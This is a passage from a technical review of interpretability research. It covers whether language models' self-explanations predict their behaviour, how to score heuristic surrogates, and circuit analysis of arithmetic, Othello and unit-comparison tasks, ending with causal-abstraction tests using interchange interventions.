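More recent studies find that a model's explanations of its own answers do help readers predict its behavior. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, gave readers, both people and language models, a yes/no question and the studied model's answer, then asked them to predict its answer to a modified question. Adding the model's explanation helped the people and raised accuracy by about 0.30 for a weak language model and 0.15 for a stronger one, which already predicted more answers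 correctly without it. On one kind of question, the weak language model scored only 40.5% without explanations, presumably because readers could decline to guess, so part of its gain may come from guessing more often.

Gains are hard to compare when readers start from different levels. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

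normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

The normalized gain is the increase in prediction accuracy divided by the largest increase possible. If explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 86%, the normalized gain is 0.06 / 0.20, or 30%. In one study, 18 models made judgements such as whether a patient has heart disease. Five other models then predicted each model's answer for a similar case that differed in at most two features. The normalized gain ranged from 11% to 37%.

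Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. For the Qwen 3 family, this reduced the gain only from 34.2% to 31.2%, and the other families lost between 1.7 and 4.3 points. The researchers take the difference as evidence that models have some special knowledge of themselves. But most of the gain apparently came from reading any sensible argument for the answer.

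Between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2's answer was to let a car hit four men rather than swerve into four women, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. But when the men and women were exchanged, its answer was to swerve.

These findings need not contradict *ALMANACS*, because an explanation can add more when the reader has little other information. In *ALMANACS*, GPT-4 had ten examples of the model's behaviour on similar questions even without explanations, while the readers in the 2026 studies had only one.

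Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for unexpected behaviour in real conversations and tested possible causes by editing the prompts. Google's Gemma 3 misread a short program in 26 of 30 attempts, apparently because two of the program's variables were named "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in 1 of 30 attempts. The heuristic "Gemma infers the range from the variable names" correctly predicts that it will make this mistake less often on the edited prompt.

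Karvonen and colleagues then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict which edits would change a model's behaviour. Three tools that turn the model's activations into words or labelled features did not improve Claude's predictions. One tool's outputs usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect.

A reader can also predict a model's output well without using the explanation. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, had language models predict the labels that text classifiers would assign. The classifier was wrong on half of the test items, so always giving the correct label would score 50%. Given only the names of the possible labels, with no examples or explanations, the language models scored over 70% on several datasets. On those datasets, they must have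 matched at least 40% of the classifiers' errors, perhaps because the language models misclassified the same texts or because some official labels were wrong.

Hiding the label names behind codes such as "Class_1" created a new loophole. A fake explanation that only revealed the name behind each code scored higher than the explanations from all the real concept-based methods, although it contained no information about how the classifier worked.

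### Scoring a surrogate

A surrogate should be tested on inputs that were not used to fit it or choose its rules. If the aim is to predict behaviour in new situations, the test inputs should also contain new words or names, as in *ALMANACS*. A random split of similar questions mostly tests whether the surrogate can predict outputs for inputs close to those used to fit it.

A rule's score should be compared with a trivial baseline, such as the accuracy of always guessing the model's most common answer or that of readers who have not seen the explanation. Researchers must measure this baseline again whenever the model changes. *Self-CTRL* (2026) reports that training a model to act in line with its explanations made it more predictable even to readers who did not see them, raising their accuracy from 73.0% to 78.5%. If readers with the explanations then reached 82%, the normalized gain (the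 share of the baseline's errors eliminated) would be 33% against the old baseline but only 16% against the new one.

The rules compared with a proposed heuristic should include the correct one, because a competent model's behaviour mostly resembles it. For ordinary text, the actual next token can stand in for the correct rule's prediction. It matched the top prediction of Nguyen's model 69.6% of the time on TinyStories and 54.9% on Wikipedia, compared with 56.7% and 43.9% for the n-gram procedure fixed in advance. Nobody can use the next token to predict the model's output before the text exists, but the comparison shows that much of the n-gram procedure's agreement with the model could come from both predicting the text correctly.

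High overall agreement can therefore hide the fact that a rule does no better than chance on the questions where rival rules predict different answers. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions about which of two countries is larger, with every pair in both orders. In 800 questions, the more familiar country is also the larger one, and the model always picks it. In the other 200, the model picks the first-named country 180 times, and its remaining 20 choices favour neither size nor familiarity. The rules "pick the larger country" and "pick the more familiar country" each match 90% of the model's answers overall, but only half of its answers to those 200 questions.

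| Surrogate | Matches on the 800 | Matches on the 200 | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the more familiar country | 800 | 100 | 90% |
| Pick the larger country (correct rule) | 800 | 100 | 90% |
| Pick the first-named country | 400 | 180 | 58% |
| Pick the larger country if it is also more familiar, otherwise the first-named | 800 | 180 | 98% |

The familiarity heuristic and the correct rule each predict 90% of the model's choices overall, but do no better than chance on the 200 questions where they differ. The position rule has the lowest overall score but predicts 90% of the model's choices on those 200 questions.

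No surrogate can perfectly predict a model whose answers to the same question vary. Mayne and colleagues estimated this limit by asking two models the same questions repeatedly. For Qwen3-32B, always predicting the model's most likely answer would have given a normalized gain of 77.8%, compared with 35.6% using its explanations.

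## Looking for the heuristic inside the model

Even a surrogate that predicted every answer would not show how the model computes them, as the first section explains. To add two numbers, for example, a model could work digit by digit and carry, combine many rough rules, or look up stored sums. There are 90,601 ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 300, few enough for a model with billions of parameters to memorise their sums. To tell these methods apart, researchers change the model's activations while it runs and see how the answer changes.

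### Activation patching and ablation

Activation patching copies part of one computation into another. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, use the prompt "226 − 68 =", to which the right answer is 158. The procedure has three steps:

1. Run the model on a second prompt with a different answer, such as "21 + 17 =", and save its activations.
2. Run it on "226 − 68 =", but overwrite the output of one component, such as an attention head or an MLP layer, with the saved value.
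3. Compare the probabilities of 158 and 38 with those from an ordinary run.

If 158 becomes less probable and 38 more probable, the component carried information that matters for the answer. With P for probabilities before the change, P* for those after it, r for the right answer and r′ for the other one, the effect is

E = ½ [ (P*(r′) − P(r′)) / P(r′) + (P(r) − P*(r)) / P*(r) ].

Suppose patching one layer halves the probability of 158, from 0.8 to 0.4, and doubles that of 38, from 0.001 to 0.002. Both terms are then 1, so E is also 1.

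Ablation switches a component off by setting its output to zero or to its average over many prompts. Using the average usually disrupts the model less, because some components' outputs are never near zero in normal use. Ablating a component tests whether the model needs it, while ablating everything else tests whether the component is enough by itself. The two tests can give different results. If two components can each do a job alone, each is enough, but the model can lose either one and still do the job.

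### The arithmetic circuit

Nikankin and colleagues studied four models, focusing on Llama 3 8B. For each of the four basic operations, they patched components on 100 prompts that the model answered correctly.

The results suggest that the model computes the answer in three stages. The first MLP layer processes each number separately, and some of its neurons respond to, for instance, numbers above 100 or numbers ending in 8. A few attention heads then copy information to the position of the "=" sign, one from the first number, one from the operator and one from the second number. MLP layers in the second half of the network turn this information into an answer. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read the answer from the activations, succeeded only at the "=" sign and only from layer 16 of 32 onwards.

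Researchers call a set of components that together perform a task a circuit. To test this one, Nikankin and colleagues set everything outside it to its average activity and calculated

faithfulness = (N(circuit) − N(nothing)) / (N(whole model) − N(nothing)).

N is the logit of the right answer divided by the highest logit of any token, where a logit is the raw score from which the model calculates a token's probability. N(nothing) is N when every component is set to its average. Faithfulness averaged 0.96 over the four operations. It was lowest for multiplication, at 0.90, even though that circuit had 20 attention heads and the others had six.

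The researchers conclude that the circuit accounts for 96% of the model's performance, but this figure measures faithfulness, not accuracy. If the right answer has a logit of 19 and a wrong one has 20, N is 0.95 even though the model gives the wrong answer.

They then examined individual neurons in the later MLP layers. Each neuron computes a single number, its activation, from the layer's input, and adds a fixed list of numbers, scaled by its activation, to the running total. Patching the neurons one at a time showed that few had much effect. Keeping only the 200 most important in each later layer, about 1.5% of the total, was enough for high faithfulness. The important neurons depend on the operation, and roughly 45% of those for each operation were unique to it.

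### Matching neurons to rules

To find out what these neurons respond to, the researchers plotted each one's activation for every pair of operands. One neuron in layer 24 responds strongly to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180. Its output raises the logits of results in that range, so when the correct answer is 158, it raises the logits of many wrong answers too.

Other neurons respond to a remainder (such as an even first operand), a pattern of digits (such as a 1 in the hundreds place and a 2 in the units) or two equal operands. Some division neurons favour a small set of unrelated results. Neurons that respond to only one operand often do not favour particular answers and seem to prepare information for later layers.

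Rules like these can identify an answer together even though none can do so alone. Suppose one neuron boosts results from 150 to 180, a second boosts results ending in 8, and a third boosts results that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The first two rules leave 158, 168 and 178, and only 158 satisfies the third. No neuron has to exclude the wrong answers completely, because the contributions add up and the model picks the result with the highest total.

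A program matched neurons to rules by comparing the prompts that fit a rule with each neuron's top prompts. For example, one rule covers subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and 4,216 prompts fit it when operands run from 0 to 300. The program took the 4,216 prompts on which a neuron was most active or, for neurons that promote particular answers, those on which it contributed most to the right answer. If at least 60% of these prompts fit the rule, the program counted the neuron as implementing it. By this standard, 91% of the 3,200 top neurons for each operation matched at least one rule.

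The same overlap is stronger evidence for some rules than for others. Only about 9% of subtractions with a non-negative result give an answer between 150 and 180, so an overlap of 60% is far above what an unrelated neuron would reach. But about half of all prompts have an even first operand, so an unrelated neuron would reach about 50% on that rule. The 91% may therefore include very loose matches as well as close ones. The program also tried many ranges and remainders on each neuron, which makes it easier to find some match.

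These rules differ from the heuristics in earlier sections because a single rule, such as "the result is between 150 and 180", does not pick an answer. The whole collection of rules gives an answer, which is sometimes wrong. Sasaki and colleagues define their heuristics from the task and test them partly with interchange interventions. They point out that Nikankin and colleagues start from the neurons instead.

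### Removing the rules

The researchers tested the rules with two ablation experiments. In the first, they switched off all the neurons matched to one rule. They then tested the model on 100 prompts where the rule applies and 100 where it does not, all of which the model normally answers correctly. Accuracy usually fell more on the prompts where the rule applies, as the account predicts, but it fell by only 29 percentage points on average, from about 95%.

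Nikankin and colleagues give two reasons. First, some neurons respond to only some of the prompts that fit their rule, so removing them cannot affect the others. Second, each prompt relies on several kinds of rule. Suppose eight rules each add 1 to the logit of the correct answer, 158, and five of them also add 1 to the logit of the next-highest answer, 168, so that 158 leads by 3. Removing one of the five shared rules leaves the lead unchanged, and removing one of the other three reduces it to 2. The model would start to make mistakes only after losing several rules.

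The second experiment therefore removed several rules at once. For each prompt, the researchers listed the rules that fit its operands and result, then switched off the neurons that best matched those rules. This lowered accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons whose rules did not fit the prompt. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

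This is good evidence that the labels predict which neurons matter for which sums. It is weaker evidence that the model lacks a more general procedure, because the control neurons were probably less active on those prompts, and switching off an inactive neuron has little effect. Any mechanism that uses different neurons for different sums might produce the same result.

The account also explains the model's mistakes less well than its successes. In a comparison of 50 right and 50 wrong answers, the wrong ones had more matching neurons on average, so a shortage of rules did not cause the mistakes. The neurons' total contribution to the right answer was only slightly lower when the model failed.

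Pythia's developers published copies of the model saved during training, so the researchers could check whether it had first used a different mechanism. They found no sign of one. The final rules appeared gradually, and in the earlier copies, neurons that kept their rule until the end accounted for an average of 79% of what all the rule neurons contributed. Removing the neurons that fit a prompt also destroyed accuracy in every copy they tested. However, the earliest copy tested already did arithmetic well, so a different mechanism could have existed before it.

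Three choices limit these conclusions. The researchers built the circuit only from prompts that the model answered correctly, so it may not describe how the model handles the others. They used numbers that the model reads as single tokens, and they acknowledge that a model reading one digit at a time, as the Qwen3 models mostly do, might work differently. They also chose the categories themselves after looking at the neurons. If a neuron followed a rule that people do not find natural, they would have left it among the 9% without a match or forced it into the nearest category.

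### The same sums in words and code

If the rules apply to arithmetic in general, the same neurons should implement them when a problem is written in another form. Models can be much better at one form than another. Llama 3.2 1B got 21% of multiplications right when they were written in symbols and 73% when they were written as Python code. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) identified the important neurons in each of three Llama 3 models separately for symbols, code and word problems, and kept those that were important for all three forms.

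For addition and subtraction in Llama 3 8B, about 100 to 500 neurons per layer were enough to bring faithfulness close to that of the full model. This test left the attention heads and the first half of the network intact. For problems that the model solved in one form but not in another, copying the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction and 80% to 85% in multiplication. Copying the same number of random neurons corrected almost none.

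Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures come from different activity in a shared circuit, not from separate circuits. The experiment is evidence for a shared final stage, but it does not explain the failures. The neurons at that stage are already producing the answer, so copying their activity from a successful run largely copies the answer too. The mistake may have happened earlier, for example when the attention heads copied the numbers.

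Their evidence that neurons keep the same rules is mixed. Only 30.6% of the shared neurons had exactly the same set of rule types in all three forms, and the share ranged from 20% for multiplication to 54% for addition. This test is strict because a neuron can have several types. The sets for any two forms overlapped by 0.75 on average, where 1 means identical. The neurons evidently do similar work in all three forms, but a rule found with symbols may need changing before it describes the same neuron in a word problem.

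### OthelloGPT

The board game Othello is a more controlled case because researchers can write down the rule for legal moves exactly. A player may move to an empty square if a horizontal, vertical or diagonal line of the opponent's pieces runs from it to one of the player's own. OthelloGPT is an eight-layer transformer with 25 million parameters, trained on sequences of random legal moves to predict which moves are legal next. Although it receives only the moves as input, linear probes can read from its activations whether each square is empty, the current player's or the opponent's. Editing the activations to represent a different board changes the moves it predicts, so the model uses this information.

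Researchers who examined the model in 2024 found that it works out the state of the board using many rules that each cover a few squares. One rule is roughly "if someone plays A4, and B4 and C4 are not empty, count B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's". This gives the wrong result when B4 or C4 belongs to the current player, and later layers then have to correct it. Some neurons respond mainly to how many moves have passed, which is useful because edge and corner squares are more often legal late in the game.

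For the second step, predicting legal moves, the researchers listed 1,036 patterns of pieces that make a move legal. Neurons in three of the middle layers detected 75% of these patterns almost perfectly. But ablating a pattern neuron in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of its move by only 1.5% on average. In the last layer, ablation raised the probability by 15%, so those neurons normally lower it. The researchers suggest that this helps the model spread its probability evenly over the legal moves, which training on random games rewards.

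The rules for the two steps are heuristics in different senses. The rule about A4 is sometimes wrong, but a neuron that detects a legal pattern exactly is never wrong, and a complete list of such patterns would be the correct rule. OthelloGPT could therefore contain many local rules and still play legally almost all the time, and in fact its top prediction is illegal only about once in 10,000 moves. Relatedly, Nikankin and colleagues argue that local rules can be enough for a board game but are unlikely to cover all of arithmetic.

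The researchers' best guess was that OthelloGPT is a bag of heuristics, but they could not rule out that it had also learned a single compact algorithm. The structure of transformers is one argument against such an algorithm. OthelloGPT cannot keep a finished board and update it after every move, as a person would, because it finishes working out each board only in its later layers, and the early layers cannot use that result when they process the next move. It has to rebuild the board from partial results, and many local rules may be the most practical way to do that. A network this large also has room for thousands of rules, so a smaller one might have learned something more compact.

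### Compact programs in small networks

Other small networks do learn compact algorithms. The standard example is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock: with 12 hours, 9 + 5 = 2. Several studies found that small networks trained only on this task represent each number as an angle and add the angles. On the clock, 9 is 270 degrees and 5 is 150 degrees. They add up to 420 degrees, which is the same direction as 60 degrees, or 2. A network can do this with sines and cosines, because

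cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

The same calculation works for every pair of numbers, so the network does not need separate rules for different ranges.

Networks sometimes reach such a solution long after memorising their training examples. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) recounts that a researcher discovered this after forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday. For a long time the network seemed only to memorise, and then it abruptly began to solve new problems. This change, known as grokking, typically reduces measures of the network's internal complexity. A bag of rules found early in training may therefore be replaced later, although Nikankin and colleagues saw no such replacement in Pythia.

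*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for automatically extracting compact algorithms from transformers. RASP is a family of programming languages whose operations resemble those of a transformer. The method first rewrites the whole network as a program, which can match the network exactly if one rescaling step behaves linearly. This program is far too long to read, so the method removes every part that has little effect on the output and replaces the remaining parts with standard operations where possible. The paper counts an extraction as successful if the short program makes the same predictions as the network on at least 90% of inputs.

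The full programs for two networks that find the most frequent character in a text had 56 and 16,201,616 lines. Both shrank to the same three lines, which in effect count each character and pick the highest count. Another network copied strings with no repeated character. Its program records which character came before each position, then finds the position that followed the current character and outputs the character there. If the string is "cat" and the network has just written "a", it outputs "t", the character after "a".

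The method found these programs mainly in networks that also worked on inputs longer than those in training. The researchers trained the networks on inputs of up to about 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. The method recovered a program for all eight algorithmic tasks where the network handled the longer inputs, and for none of the other three. In a second group of tasks, on simple artificial languages, it recovered a program for nine of the 14 where the network handled longer inputs and for none of the other three.

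If the method finds no short program, that is weak evidence that a network uses a bag of heuristics, because the method also failed on five networks that generalised well. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the method can miss a program that exists. They also doubt that any short program could describe a whole language model, though one might describe how a model performs a single task.

### Clocks and digits in large models

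Large models may also use something like the clock method. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) proposes that they represent a number as a helix, which encodes both the number's size and its position in repeating cycles, such as the cycle of last digits from 0 to 9. In the paper's main model, MLP layers 14 to 18 combine the helices of the two numbers being added into a helix for their sum, and later layers use it to produce the answer. At some layers, a nine-parameter helix for the sum fits the activations better than a general-purpose summary with 27 dimensions.

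Much of this is compatible with the rules that Nikankin and colleagues found. A neuron that responds to a number's place in a cycle of ten can be active for every number ending in 8, and one that responds to size can be active for every number above 100. The helix is a representation that makes it possible for neurons to be active when these rules describe. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use such periodic features, and regard them as one part of a larger mechanism on which some of the heuristics rely.

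The two accounts disagree about whether the model calculates the sum before it chooses an answer. If layers 14 to 18 build one representation of the sum that works for all operands, the later rule neurons only read out the result, and the model has a general but imprecise procedure. On the heuristic account, the model reaches the answer only by combining the effects of many partial rules. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* reports that the helix for the sum has a causal effect on the output, which favours the first view. But this effect does not show how the earlier layers produce the helix, and they might use their own bag of rules.

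*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) suggests another way to combine the accounts. It proposes that models have separate circuits for the units, tens and hundreds. In Llama 3 8B, many of the neurons most closely tied to a single digit showed the kinds of pattern that Nikankin and colleagues had labelled heuristics. These neurons might therefore be parts of a digit-by-digit method rather than an alternative to one. The researchers call this evidence preliminary because they examined a small set of neurons and judged them by eye.

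Beckmann and Queloz argue more generally that compact circuits and cruder heuristics coexist in the same model. If so, finding one does not rule out the other, and researchers have to measure how much each contributes to a given set of answers.

### Where shortcuts appear in a classifier

Researchers can test when and in which layers a known shortcut appears in a fine-tuned classifier. Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux (2025), in *Supervised and Unsupervised Probing of Shortcut Learning*, fine-tuned a 24-layer BERT on increasing numbers of MNLI pairs. They trained separate probes on MNLI and HANS to predict the correct label from the model's activations. If the word-overlap heuristics shape the activations, the label should be harder to predict on HANS than on MNLI. The table shows the probes' accuracy at layer 23. Guessing would give about 50%.

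| Fine-tuning examples | MNLI | HANS | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 61% | −2 |
| 25 | 59% | 67% | −8 |
| 100 | 58% | 68% | −10 |
| 1,000 | 71% | 70% | 1 |
| 8,000 | 73% | 58% | 15 |
| 16,000 | 86% | 72% | 14 |
| 16,000, half from HANS | 83% | 83% | 0 |

The probes showed no sign of the heuristics before fine-tuning, and a clear gap only with 8,000 examples or more. In the two models trained on the most MNLI data, the probes stayed below 60% for the first 19 layers, and the gap was largest in the last five. The researchers conclude that larger fine-tuning sets make models rely more on the heuristics. Their results support this up to 8,000 examples, but the gap did not grow with 16,000.

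The model trained on 16,000 MNLI pairs answered HANS items at about chance level, while the probe predicted the right label 72% of the time. Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux infer that the model contains relevant information that it does not use in its answers. This is possible, but each HANS template has only one right label, so a probe could also do well by learning which label goes with each sentence type, for example that sentences with "unless" are not entailments, even if BERT does not represent entailment in general. Testing the probe on templates it had not been trained on would separate these explanations.

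A second probe, trained without labels, supports the same conclusion. It looks for a property of the activations that takes opposite values for a statement and its negation. After fine-tuning, it worked fairly well on MNLI, but its accuracy on HANS stayed near 50% unless the fine-tuning data included HANS items. The study does not show which layers cause the wrong answers, because neither probe changes the activations.

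### Extracting rules from attention

The arithmetic studies started from a task and looked for the neurons involved, but researchers can also write a rule for each part of a model, whatever task it serves. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) did this for attention heads in GPT-2 small, an early language model. They first used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large set, and then calculated from each head's weights which earlier features switch each of its output features on or off.

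The resulting rules have three forms:

- A skip-gram rule switches a feature on when one word follows another at any distance, such as "If" and later "then".
- An absence rule switches it off when some other word is present. One feature responds to "://" followed by "com", as at the end of a web address, but "twitter" in the text suppresses it.
- A counting rule depends on how often a word appears. One feature becomes more active as "games" is repeated.

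Absence rules are easy to miss because researchers usually interpret a feature by reading the texts that activate it most. If a feature responds to web addresses except those containing "twitter", those texts would show web addresses but not the exception. Experiments on the first layer confirmed the effect: adding suppressing words to texts that activated a feature made it less active.

For most features, about 100 skip-gram rules gave a good description, although the fit was worse in higher layers. A hundred rules is a long description for one feature of one head. The test was also fairly easy, since the rules only had to distinguish texts on which a feature was most active from texts on which it was inactive. It left out texts that activated the feature weakly, where a rule is most likely to be wrong.

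Two papers divide attention into parts in other ways. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, split the calculation that decides which tokens a head attends to into interpretable components, such as categories of meaning. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits the weights themselves. In one attention layer, it finds a component that responds to the word "it" and another that responds to words such as "there", which often come before a form of "to be". These components could become the conditions of a rule, but a description of behaviour also has to specify what the model does when several are active at once.

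### The heuristics hypothesis

In 2024 some interpretability researchers generalised from findings like these to the heuristics hypothesis. They proposed that everything a neural network computes is a combination of heuristics, and that people could understand the network by finding them. A heuristic here is a simple, local function learned from the training data, such as a lookup or a small logical rule. Each layer contains many heuristics, and later layers use their outputs.

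Critics object that this definition makes the hypothesis true of any computation, so it predicts nothing about a particular network. Every computer program, for example, can be broken down into logic gates, each simple enough to explain in a sentence. But nobody could understand a large program by reading a list of its gates, so simple parts don't guarantee that people can understand the whole.

A defender of the hypothesis conceded that one can decompose almost anything into heuristics if their number is unlimited, but held that the claim that people will be able to understand the result could prove false. One critic suggested making the hypothesis more precise with numerical limits, such as requiring each heuristic to depend on fewer than five others or to pass on no more than 30 bits of information. The defender preferred to do more experiments before committing to any limits, which is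 reasonable for a research programme but leaves the hypothesis untestable in the meantime.

Researchers have disagreed about whether GPT-4 solves shift ciphers with an algorithm or with heuristics. Besides the effects of probability and frequency described earlier, GPT-4 did better on short shifts than their frequency would predict. One side took this as evidence of an algorithm that moves letters one step at a time and sometimes makes mistakes. The other side replied that the model might have heuristics for moving a letter by one place and a limited ability to apply them repeatedly. These could be two descriptions of the same computation, and researchers can't test which is right until both sides say what would count as an algorithm.

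The evidence is also biased toward simple rules. They are easier to find than complicated mechanisms, so researchers will tend to report them even if much of the network works differently.

The question becomes testable if we use the stricter definition from the first section and add that a bag of heuristics contains no single general procedure. The three-line program for finding the most frequent character is then a counterexample, because one procedure handles texts of every length the researchers tried. For arithmetic, one could count how many rules a description needs as the numbers grow. A bag of range rules needs new rules for results between 1,000 and 2,000, while column addition repeats the same step for one more digit. Nikankin and colleagues used operands no larger than 300, so their experiments do not show how the number of rules would grow.

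## Comparing rival descriptions and stating how approximate they are

Researchers first need a standard for when a description is true of a network before they can ask whether the network uses one procedure or a bag of rules. A common standard is causal abstraction, which treats the network and the description each as a system of variables that affect one another. The network's variables are its thousands of activations, while the description has only a few variables. The description counts as true if each of its variables corresponds to some of the network's activations, and if changing a variable has the same effect on the answer as changing the matching activations.

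### Swapping activity between two inputs

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain the test with a network that adds three numbers. Suppose the description is "add the first two numbers, store the sum, then add the third". The researcher runs the network on 4 + 5 + 6 and saves the activity at the place where it supposedly stores the sum of the first two numbers, then runs it on 1 + 2 + 3 but replaces the activity at that place with the saved copy. According to the description, this changes the stored sum from 3 to 9, so the network should output 9 + 3 = 12. If it does, the description passes the test.

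This operation is called an interchange intervention. It is the same as the activation patching in the previous section, but the test is stricter because the description has to predict the exact output after the swap.

A single swap can fit several descriptions, just as an agreement item fits both a heuristic and the correct rule. If the network kept the sum of the last two numbers at that place, the answer would be 1 + 11, which is also 12. Saving the activity from 4 + 5 + 9 instead separates the candidates:

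| What the swapped activity holds | Answer with activity from 4 + 5 + 6 | Answer with activity from 4 + 5 + 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | 6 | 6 |
| First number | 9 | 9 |
| Sum of the first two | 12 | 12 |
| Sum of the last two | 12 | 15 |
| Sum of all three | 15 | 18 |

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps on which the network and the description give the same answer. For n swaps,

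IIA = (1/n) Σ [network's answer after swap i = description's answer after swap i],

where the bracket is 1 if the two answers are equal and 0 if they are not. A description is exactly true only if the answers agree on every possible swap of every variable. Anything less makes it approximate, and how good a given IIA is depends on how easily the answers could agree by luck. On a balanced yes/no task, an IIA of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

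Networks seldom store each variable in its own neurons, so researchers often use distributed alignment search. It learns a rotation of the activations that should place each variable in its own set of coordinates. Researchers train the rotation on many swaps so that the network's answers match the description's, then measure IIA on held-out swaps. The requirement that each variable have a separate part of the network matters because, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out, agreement under interventions does not by itself show where the network represents each variable.

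Geiger and colleagues applied the test to natural language inference, using pairs of sentences with several interacting quantifiers and negations. A fine-tuned BERT got 88% of a hard test set right, while an older kind of network got 46%. Using swaps, they found that BERT partly followed a procedure that compares matching phrases and combines the results. They found no such structure in the older network.

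### The cues in 110 cm and 1.2 m

Sasaki and colleagues used both surrogates and swaps to compare descriptions of how models answer "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?". The right answer depends on two differences, here in base-10 logarithms:

- numeral difference: log 110 − log 1.2 = +1.96
- unit difference: log 0.01 − log 1 = −2.00

The numeral difference favours 110 cm and the unit difference favours 1.2 m. Their sum is the correct margin, which is positive when the first quantity is larger and negative when the second is. Here it is −0.04, so 1.2 m is slightly larger.

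Models do worse when the correct margin is close to zero. Qwen3-4B-Base was almost always right when one quantity was 10 to 100 times the other. When the margin was within 0.2 of zero, meaning the larger quantity was less than 1.6 times the smaller, its accuracy was 75% to 79%. This pattern alone does not favour any description, because a model that converted both quantities to metres with some error would also do worse on close comparisons.

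The researchers therefore fitted a surrogate for each candidate description to 20,000 comparisons and tested it on 5,000 others. Each surrogate adds up weighted features to predict the log-probability margin between the two answers. The candidates differ in the features they use:

- The correct margin is a single number.
- Common-unit descriptions use the size of each quantity after conversion to the same unit.
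- Component descriptions use the two numerals and the two units separately.
- Difference descriptions use the numeral difference and the unit difference, as exact numbers, as signs, or as thresholds such as "the numeral difference is above 2".

A sign records only which side has the larger numeral or the larger unit. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the numeral sign is plus and the unit sign is minus.

The next table gives the share of variance explained (R²) for Qwen3-4B-Base on metric lengths. "Near the boundary" means a correct margin within 0.2 of zero.

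| Features of the surrogate | R², all comparisons | R², near the boundary | Partial R², all comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| All heuristic features together | 0.886 | 0.687 | 0.634 |
| Thresholds on the two differences | 0.836 | 0.749 | 0.472 |
| Signs of the two differences | 0.817 | 0.763 | 0.439 |
| Thresholds on the numerals and units separately | 0.714 | 0.077 | 0.091 |
| The two differences as exact numbers | 0.712 | 0.063 | 0.071 |
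| Both quantities in a common unit | 0.692 | 0.035 | 0.007 |
| Correct margin | 0.690 | 0.022 | 0 |

Over all comparisons, the correct margin explains 0.690 of the variance and the signs explain 0.817. But near the boundary, the margin explains 0.022 and the signs explain 0.763. The signs are also the shortest of the successful descriptions, with two features compared with 38 for the thresholds, and they did slightly better than the thresholds near the boundary.

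Partial R² measures what a description adds to the correct margin, as a share of what the correct margin leaves unexplained:

partial R² = (R² of both together − R² of the correct margin) / (1 − R² of the correct margin).

The correct margin alone leaves 0.310 of the variance unexplained, and the signs explain 0.439 of that remainder, or 0.136 of the total. Together the two explain 0.826. The signs alone explain 0.817, so adding the correct margin gains less than 0.01. In a linear prediction, the signs therefore account for nearly everything the correct margin contributes, but the correct margin misses much of what the signs contribute.

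### Whether the comparison was fair to the correct rule

The surrogate treats the correct margin as a quantity with a constant effect, so it has to predict almost no preference for a close comparison such as 110 cm and 1.2 m. A model that was always right, and equally confident about close and distant comparisons, would also get a low score, because its preference would jump where the margin crosses zero. A score of 0.022 therefore does not mean that the model ignores the right answer near the boundary.

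The researchers partly answered this objection by fitting small neural networks, which can learn a jump, as surrogates. With the correct margin as input, these explained 0.356 of the variance near the boundary, much more than 0.022. With the two exact differences as inputs, they explained 0.736. Because the two differences add up to the correct margin, the gap between 0.356 and 0.736 suggests that the model's preference depends on them in some way other than through their sum.

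Another problem is that the signs alone give the correct answer when both quantities have the same unit. The task allows such pairs, and they may account for part of the signs' success near the boundary. A more direct test would compare 110 cm with 1.2 m and then 130 cm with 1.2 m. The signs are the same in both questions but the right answer changes, so a model that used only the signs would favour the same side twice.

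Simpler properties of the numerals do not explain the result. A surrogate that used differences in first digit and number of digits instead of the numeral difference explained 0.720 overall but only 0.160 near the boundary.

The signs fail in one of the five unit settings:

| Units compared | Correct margin, all | Signs, all | Correct margin, near the boundary | Signs, near the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
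| Metric length | 0.690 | 0.817 | 0.022 | 0.763 |
| Imperial length | 0.647 | 0.810 | 0.021 | 0.710 |
| Metric mass | 0.512 | 0.724 | 0.016 | 0.723 |
| Metric and imperial mass | 0.675 | 0.785 | 0.010 | 0.635 |
| Metric and imperial length | 0.777 | 0.703 | −0.057 | −0.060 |

A negative R² means that the surrogate predicted new comparisons worse than their average did. For mixed lengths, the correct margin was the better description overall, but neither description was useful near the boundary. A likely reason is that a sign treats a yard and a metre, which differ by 9%, the same as a millimetre and a mile. Thresholds, which are finer, had an R² of 0.303 near the boundary in this setting, and all the heuristic features together had an R² of 0.636.

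### What the swaps in the quantity study test

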